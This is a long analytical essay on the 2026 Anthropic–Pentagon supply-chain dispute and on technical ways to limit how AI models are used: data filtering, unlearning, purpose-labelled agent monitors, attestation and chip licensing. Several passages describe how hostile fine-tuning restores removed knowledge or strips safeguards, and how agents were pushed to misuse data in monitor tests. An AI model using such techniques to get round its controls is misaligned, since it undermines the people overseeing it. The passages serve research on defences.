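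American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product can only ask, but the Department later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason to distrust the company.

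The bans were also less precise than they sound. A system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator is autonomous, but few people would want to forbid it. An agency that searches location records for one foreign spy may have to process the movements of many Americans. Somebody would have had to decide whether the bans covered such uses, and the Department did not want Anthropic to make that decision.

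### The "any lawful use" memorandum

In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum on AI strategy. It required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. One subsection was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

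Such a clause is close to the opposite of purpose limitation, because a supplier that signs it agrees in advance to every purpose the law permits. Unless the contract says otherwise, that presumably includes purposes that become lawful after signing.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Department, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to March. Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

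Michael has said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits. Even so, an officer who might need an exception during an attack has good reason to dislike having to call Anthropic for it.

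### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department shut a company out of its procurement. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

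Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and during the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

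Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also objected to Anthropic's terms of service, its questions about how the military used Claude and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 supply-chain law go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit),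 while challenges under the older law do not.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on the substance on 27 August. She set aside the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces the law to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks.

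The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had told the Department openly, over several months, which uses it would not allow. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term.

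The government's technical argument had also failed by then. Michael had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic shutting Claude off during a mission. The government did not answer Anthropic's sworn statements that it had no access to deployed models, and its lawyers argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Judge Lin replied that the Department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Anthropic's inability to enforce its own bans therefore helped it win the case, though it also made the bans weak as purpose limits.

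She also found that the Department had skipped steps the law requires. It had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such analysis. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

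She found that the government violated due process by blacklisting Anthropic without notice or a chance to respond, and violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. She pointed out that the bans had been in place for two years without trouble, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

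The judgment did not protect the bans themselves. Judge Lin repeated that the Department may choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She ruled only that the Department could not punish the company in these ways for refusing and for saying why. Anthropic also lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department

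The government issued the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case was pending. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

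The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny quotes the main passages of both opinions.

Katsas relied on the wider wording of the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. He concluded that the Act does not require a bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

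Anthropic argued, as it had in California, that it can't turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't be expected to use models that "remain trapped in amber". The two judges in the majority had shown the same concern at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

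The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. It held that the need for speed allowed him to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It also found that any fault in the original notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had received the Department's supporting material on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

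Henderson argued that "manipulate", read alongside nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

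| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 supply-chain Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
| Main reason the court found for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Prior notice | The Department should have given it | The Department could give it afterwards |
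| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why the Department acted, which the wording does not explain. A government filing in Judge Lin's court counts against the majority's view. In it, the government wrote that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Department's terms on 27 February.

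Henderson is also more convincing on the statute, at least on its consequences. Software suppliers have many ordinary ways to deny a product's function, such as suspending the service over an unpaid bill. If motive is irrelevant, the definition seems to cover all of them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The majority's practical point is stronger, because the Department does depend on new versions that only Anthropic can train, and testing may not reveal everything the training has done.

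The ruling creates a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce limits on how its product is used. Katsas counted Anthropic's influence over Claude's training as a source of risk, even though the company could not control deployed copies. A supplier that could technically block forbidden uses would have a more direct way to deny the product's function, so it would presumably be easier to designate.

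### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's ruling and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supports the request, as do other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

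The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition as of early December 2026. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In California, the government appealed against the temporary March injunction on 2 April. Both sides then asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The California appeal does not cover the August judgment.

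The 2018 designation stands for now, and it affects companies that had no part in the dispute. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. But in April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

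### What rival firms accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published parts of it the next day. The agreement lets the Department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had red lines, including against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

For now, the clause on weapons adds little to existing rules. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main policy, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, the clause would keep today's policy in force for OpenAI's models even if the Department later relaxed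 it for everyone else.

OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause in early March after public criticism. The revised text bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. American agencies have bought such data without a warrant, so on its face the clause forbids a practice they have treated as lawful. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data as a by-product, and the clause opens by tying itself to applicable law.

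OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems around them, and that some of its security-cleared staff are involved. A supplier in that position might notice a forbidden use and might be able to block it. That could matter more than the wording, although outsiders can't check how much these staff see or what they could stop. Amodei called the arrangements "safety theater" in a message to employees that leaked in March.

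OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to claim less for the company when he spoke to his staff. According to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told them they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

The other large developers appear to have kept weaker limits on use. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work before the February deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. That statement may be no more binding than Kintsugi's list of intended uses.

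Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers and filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The best case for the Department rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut his budget, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier sets its own list of forbidden uses, officers will have to remember which model they may use for what, and the lists may change with a company's leadership or commercial interests. Thayer (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology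 keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will be available when they need it.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. It has tested Claude more than anyone else has, and it judged that the model was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. Stating that limit is like stating the heaviest load a crane can safely lift, which doesn't give the crane's maker control of the building site. The Department can reply that it also tests the models, on its own scenarios, and knows more about combat. This kind of limit should also expire as models become more reliable, unless Anthropic finds another reason for it.

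The ban on surveillance rests on a different argument, because Claude may be very good at surveillance. Anthropic argues that the law was written assuming limits on what the government could do with the data it held. An agency could always buy the location records of a million phones, but it had a limited number of analysts to work out who had visited a particular clinic or attended a particular protest. A model can do that work for everyone in the dataset. Each step may be lawful on its own, but Congress never debated the combined result. In its 1983 census ruling, Germany's constitutional court raised a similar concern about combining data.

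The usual answer is that Congress should change the law. That would be ideal, because a statute would bind every supplier and agency, whereas Anthropic's ban bound only the users of Claude. But legislation may take years, and the Department wanted an answer from Anthropic in three days. In the meantime, a supplier that believes its product will be used for something harmful but lawful does not have to help, just as a printer does not have to print every legal pamphlet.

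The two sides disagreed about less than their public statements suggest. Anthropic accepted that the Department could stop buying Claude, and Thayer accepts that Anthropic could stop selling it. They disagreed about whether a supplier can keep selling a model while limiting its use, and what the government may do to a supplier that tries. The rival contracts show that such a limit achieves little when only one company imposes it. The Department has lost access to Claude, or soon will, but it can carry out any lawful surveillance with a competitor's model unless that competitor's contract forbids it.

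### What neither court decided

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have enforced its bans against the government. Nobody alleged that the Department had broken them, and Anthropic sued over being punished for keeping them in the contract.

A lawsuit over a breach would have faced several obstacles. Anthropic supplied much of its technology through partners such as Palantir, and a subcontractor usually can't sue the government for breach because its contract is with the partner. It could sue the partner, but the partner might know as little about the forbidden use as Anthropic did. A company that contracts directly with the government can generally claim money for a breach, but the court that hears the claim has little power to order an agency to stop. Copyright would not help much, even if it protects weights, because American law limits an owner to compensation when the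 government infringes. The evidence would probably also be classified. When a private customer breaches a licence or contract, the developer can at least ask a judge to forbid the use.

The courts also did not decide whether the uses Anthropic banned would have been lawful. The Department insisted only on being free to do whatever the law allows. Without a ruling on what the law allows, neither side could say exactly how much the bans restricted the Department's lawful uses.

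Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have let the government make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans, or train a new version that would carry out the uses the company had refused.

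## Technical controls on what a model can do and where it runs

Anthropic's two bans existed only in a contract, and the company could not detect or stop a breach. Technical controls don't depend on the customer keeping a promise. A developer can leave an ability out of the model, a data owner can make data usable by only one model, software can check the purpose of each request, and a chip can block the weights from running. Most of these controls restrict what a model can do or where it can run, which is often a poor substitute for restricting why someone uses it.

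### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter a model's training data so that it contains little or nothing about a dangerous subject. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap in knowledge, whereas a licence often gets lost after the model changes hands once or twice.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. To avoid handling dangerous material, the team measured harmless knowledge from neighbouring topics, such as how viruses carry genes into cells. A program first searched every training document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed this check and went into the training set. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then reviewed the rest and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded every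 document the word list had caught. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The team trained several models from scratch on 550 billion word fragments each. The models all had 6.9 billion weights and differed only in the filtering. The usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

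They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. A more important result for ordinary redeployment is that fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke the safeguards added after training but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts a model to its own product can therefore remove such safeguards by accident, a risk that filtering avoids.

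The models were weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. A filtered model answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could get the missing information in the same way, although its user could also read the abstract without the model.

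Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from models while keeping biology. They deleted individual words and phrases from the training text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had deleted whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were deleted. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. The leading models are far larger, so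 the trend may not hold for them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns of high costs and filtering errors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They note that one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective, and that developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to work out why. They also leave open whether filtering can separate the ability to attack computers from the ability to defend them, since both draw on the same knowledge.

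### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one. They call this unlearning. A typical method fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal processing of the unwanted subject while leaving its processing of everything else unchanged.

Fine-tuning can restore much of what a developer removes from an open-weight model. Researchers who develop unlearning methods often report that their models withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of model, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared a leading unlearning method with their own filtering method and found that the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning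 as the filtered model to match an ordinary one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that a developer cannot prove a removal permanent just by showing that no trace of the information remains. It constructs a case in which the original training excluded a dataset completely, yet the model recovers the information in a single step of further training. How quickly a model relearns something depends on how its weights respond to further training, as well as on what they contain.

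These results matter for the model deletion orders described earlier, because a company facing one will probably offer to unlearn the unlawfully used data instead of destroying the weights. A regulator could reasonably accept that offer for a hosted model, where the company controls any later fine-tuning. For an open-weight model the offer is worth much less, and it should at least come with tests by someone outside the company. Tests against hostile fine-tuning are uncommon even for safety. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running them before release.

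### Models that do only one thing

A developer can also avoid unwanted abilities by training a small model for a single task. A model trained only to read invoices can't plan a cyberattack, even if its developer never considered that risk. In this respect, a single-task model is closer to purpose limitation than a filtered general-purpose model, whose developer has to name each thing to leave out.

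Many specialised products, however, are fine-tuned general-purpose models that keep abilities beyond their intended use. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and seldom changes the abilities themselves. A recruitment tool built on Llama may therefore still have most of Llama's abilities, and a later holder could recover them. A developer who wants a model without those wider abilities has to train one from scratch, which costs more and often gives a worse product.

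Even a truly specialised model may have dangerous uses within its speciality. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained on genomes from across the living world and could in principle help people design viruses. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded many viral proteins. A 2025 study found that further training improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to say how much protection the filtering gave.

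### One ability, several purposes

Filtering, unlearning and specialisation limit an ability, and an ability usually has more than one use. Rathi and Radford's filtered model can't help a poisoner choose a drug or a nurse check a dose. They picked medicine only as a safe stand-in for more dangerous subjects, but their result shows how much legitimate use can disappear along with an ability. The loss is also hard to confine to one part of a subject. They could teach the filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but it was bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to train it to answer questions about one and refuse the other.

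Limiting the abilities of Kintsugi's depression model would achieve almost nothing, because an employer screening job applicants wants the same ability that a psychiatrist wants. If the developer removed that ability, it would have no product left.

Limiting an ability, such as making a virus more contagious, makes more sense when very few people have a good reason to use it. The developer can then serve those few separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a filtered model could keep the sensitive knowledge in a database and connect it only for trusted users. Some newer training methods can also produce two versions of a model, one with the ability and one without. Either arrangement would leave the open or general version harmless in that respect and let the provider consider purpose when vetting users for access to the ability, much as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable.

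### Data that only one model can use

Data owners can alter their data instead of changing the model. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds carefully chosen noise to a picture so that one authorised model can process it almost normally, while other models detect little but noise. The paper calls the altered pictures non-transferable examples.

The method relies on a model's first layer ignoring much of its input. Suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightness 3 and 4, and the authorised model begins by adding them to get 7. If the owner adds 5 to the first pixel and subtracts 5 from the second, the pixels become 8 and −1, and the sum is still 7. But a model that begins by using only the first pixel now gets 8 instead of 3. Real models take in thousands of numbers and combine them in hundreds of ways, so many such changes barely affect a given model, and these changes differ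 from model to model.

In mathematical terms, the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. The owner uses a standard decomposition of W to find k directions in which a change to the input has at most a small effect, τ, per unit of change. The noise δ consists of random amounts, of typical size σ, in those directions. Wang and colleagues prove that for any positive number t,

‖W(x + δ) − Wx‖ < τ√(kσ² + t)

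with probability at least 1 − 2kσ⁴/t². The left-hand side is the disturbance to the authorised model's first layer, and it is small if τ is small. A companion bound says that the disturbance to another model exceeds this one by at least cασs′ − τ√(kσ² + t), again with a stated probability. Here α measures how far the noise overlaps with the directions that matter to the other model, s′ is the weakest effect of any of those directions, and c is a constant that trades the size of the gap against the probability. The guarantee says something only when the first term is larger than the second. Both bounds concern the first layer, and extending them to a model's final answer takes further assumptions about the later layers.

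In tests, noise made for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, lowered that model's accuracy on a large set of photographs only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other models fell to 0.1% or less. The method worked less well when SwinV2 was the authorised model. SwinV2's own accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and one of the other models still reached 12.9%. A model with the same design as the authorised one but different weights did no better than the other unauthorised models. Retraining other models on altered pictures with the correct labels did not help an attacker either. Altering a picture took about a tenth of a millisecond.

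Wang and colleagues present this as a way to enforce purpose limitation, but it ties the data to a model without restricting what the model is used for. Suppose Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hospital could alter its patients' voice recordings so that they worked only with its own depression model. (The main tests used pictures, so this is an extrapolation.) An insurer that obtained the recordings could not usefully run them through its own model, which would protect the patients. But if the hospital sold the insurer its model, the insurer could run it on any new caller's voice and on the patients' altered recordings, for any purpose.

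The method also fails if the authorised model is open-weight, because then anyone can get the one model that can read the data. Altering the data requires access to at least some of the model's weights, which most developers of hosted models won't give to customers.

### Purpose labels on data and requests

Unlike the controls described so far, purpose-based access control takes account of the user's purpose. Each item of data is labelled with its permitted uses, each request includes a purpose, and the software refuses the request if the two don't match. According to *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026), the idea goes back to "Hippocratic databases", which attached permitted purposes to data at collection and filtered every query against them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that such techniques were designed for stored data. An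 AI agent is harder to supervise because it decides which tools to use and what to pass on.

Kahani, Barati and Addae built a monitor that checks every step an agent takes (*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). In their main example, an online shop's agent answers questions, takes orders and gives refunds. The shop declares three purposes (support, sales and marketing), assigns each of the agent's tools to one of them, and lists the data each purpose needs.

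| What the agent tries to do | Purpose label | The monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's email address and order number to give a refund | Support | Allow |
| Send a marketing email because the customer says he agreed to it yesterday | Marketing | Block, since the shop has no record of consent |
| Copy the customer's details to an analytics system | Analytics | Block, since the shop never declared this purpose |

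Now suppose the shop wants its analytics after all. It declares "support" as the purpose of the tool that copies email addresses, and the agent's instructions don't mention analytics. The monitor allows every copy because the tool has a declared purpose and support is allowed to use email addresses. The software works as designed, but the declared purpose is false, and only the shop that wrote it could have corrected it.

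The team tested the monitor on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. Without the monitor, attempts to get an agent to use data for an undeclared purpose succeeded in 8% to 100% of conversations, depending on the agent and the wording, and with it none succeeded. The researchers then made the monitor overlook 10% of the personal data it should have recognised, and up to 12% of some other kinds of violation got through. The check on purpose still caught every violation, but only because these errors did not affect the purpose labels. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor applies labels reliably, but the researchers did not test what happens when somebody writes a wrong label.

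Meta (2025) describes a system called Policy Zones, which uses purpose labels to check tens of millions of data flows a day in the company's data warehouse. Any dataset or model made from labelled data must have restrictions at least as strict as those on the original data. For example, when a team trains a spam filter on message delivery times, the filter inherits the label for messaging data, and the software blocks uses that the label doesn't allow. This is close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require, though it works only inside one company.

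A system like this might well have stopped Twitter from matching security phone numbers to advertisers' lists, at least if the matching began as an oversight. It would be much less useful against a decision by management. Meta's engineers can override the labels that the software infers, and can stop a label from spreading when they judge that the derived data is no longer sensitive. They need some power like this because nearly everything in the data warehouse would otherwise end up carrying every restriction, but it also lets Meta decide how strict the limits are. If the company published the weights of a labelled model, Meta's software could no longer check what anyone did with them.

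Other researchers take the purpose from the user's current request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which a request to summarise this month's records produces a short-lived certificate that covers reading and summarising. The agent then can't export the records, even if its account normally allows exports and a document it reads contains an instruction to do so. In 306 trials with real models, the agents completed no unsafe action, though 9% to 27% of the unsafe requests still led to a draft awaiting approval. Tightening the rules removed those drafts but made the agents much less useful. *Purpose IR* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's memory, so that an agent which has to read a whole email to book a flight keeps only what the booking requires.

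These systems protect well against an agent that goes beyond its instructions, but they can do little to constrain the person giving those instructions. Zhu and Wang define intent as what the user's request says, because software can't observe what the user has in mind. A manager who asks for a summary of sick leave by employee gets the same certificate whether she is planning cover or choosing whom to dismiss.

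### Weights that run only on approved chips

Software labels work only as long as nobody removes the software that checks them. Hardware can make that harder. A developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The proof is called attestation, and it usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
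2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, which shows that the answer is fresh.
4. If the fingerprint is on the developer's list, the developer sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in memory that the machine's owner can't normally read.

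Server processors from Intel and AMD can do this, as can NVIDIA's AI chips since the H100, and cloud companies rent out machines with it switched on. Most customers use it to keep their data secret from the cloud company. Using it to keep weights secret from the customer is technically similar but much less common.

| Control | Status | What it can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and encrypted memory | On sale | Which software gets the weights |
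| Weights locked to particular hardware | Early research for openly distributed models | Which machines can run the model |
| Computing on encrypted data | Practical only for small models | Who can get an answer |
| Model split between the user's device and a server | Research | Who can run the whole model |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Proposed | How much computing the owner can do |

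Casper and colleagues doubt that locking weights to hardware will suit more than a few niche applications, because it requires specialised equipment that smaller developers may be unable to afford. They are equally cautious about homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt questions for it, so nobody could use the model without the developer's permission. Present methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, which is fewer than even Kintsugi's small model has. When Wang and colleagues tried encrypted computation on their image classifiers, processing a single picture took more than half an hour.

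Splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server is faster. The device runs most of the layers and the server runs the rest, so the developer can end a use by switching off the server. But attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how large it has to be to prevent this.

Proposals for licensing chips go further. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested building a secure module into advanced AI chips. In one version, a chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Governments could use this to make smuggled chips useless. No manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that depend on a government's licence, and NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its chips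 do not and should not have kill switches. Military customers would presumably object too, since the Department of Defense worried that Anthropic might disable Claude.

Secure hardware also has flaws. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and then forge attestations. This is a serious weakness when the developer wants to restrict the machine's owner, but it matters little when a trusted cloud company guards the building.

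Even perfect attestation would not show what a model is used for. If the hospital and the insurer each run the depression model with the same approved software on the same type of chip, both machines load the same weights and turn a recording into a score. Each produces a valid attestation with the same fingerprint, because the score is used to treat a patient or price a policy only after it has left the machine.

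The hospital could narrow the gap by approving only software that accepts recordings signed by a clinic's patient-record system. An insurer would then need a clinic's signature, which is a real obstacle. But the signature is another purpose label. It shows that a clinic vouched for the recording, and a clinic owned by an insurer might vouch for many of the insurer's recordings. Attestation can guarantee that nobody has removed the check on the label, but people still have to judge whether the label is true.

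It also depends on the holder's cooperation, since a machine can run an unencrypted copy without attesting to anything. To identify such a copy, an investigator would need a fingerprint in the weights or one of the statistical tests that Casper and colleagues describe for determining whether one model descends from another. Like the licence scanners, these methods identify a model but don't show what it is used for.

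### What arms inspectors can see

Governments that export weapons have long had to deal with buyers who misstate their purpose. An American company normally needs a licence to sell arms abroad, and its application names the buyer and the intended use. Since 1990 the State Department has checked some of these statements through its Blue Lantern programme. Before approval or after delivery, embassy staff contact or visit the buyer to ask whether it ordered the goods, whether it still has them and how it is using them.

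The programme carries out several hundred checks in a typical year, compared with tens of thousands of licence applications. In many years, roughly a fifth or more of the completed checks have failed, for instance because the supposed buyer had never placed the order or couldn't account for the goods. The rate for all exports is probably much lower, because the department picks cases that look suspicious. But every transaction that failed a check came with paperwork stating an acceptable use. After a failed check, the department can refuse the licence, watch the buyer's later applications more closely or refer the case for prosecution.

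The inspectors provide evidence beyond the promise itself, and a model's developer would need the same kind of evidence to tell the psychiatrist from the employer. An auditor who visited the employer could see, without understanding the model's weights, that the company's recruitment software sends interview recordings to the depression model and that managers receive a ranked list. Attestation could confirm between visits that the company was still running the software she had examined.

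Models are much harder to inspect than missiles. A missile has a serial number and can be in only one place, but an employer could delete its copy of a model before the auditor arrived and download it again afterwards. For classified uses, the auditor would need a security clearance and the agency's permission. Inspection is most practical where a developer has already checked who its users are and what they plan to do, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their strongest cybersecurity models. Embassy staff likewise know from an arms export licence whom to visit. A developer that publishes open weights has no list of users to inspect.
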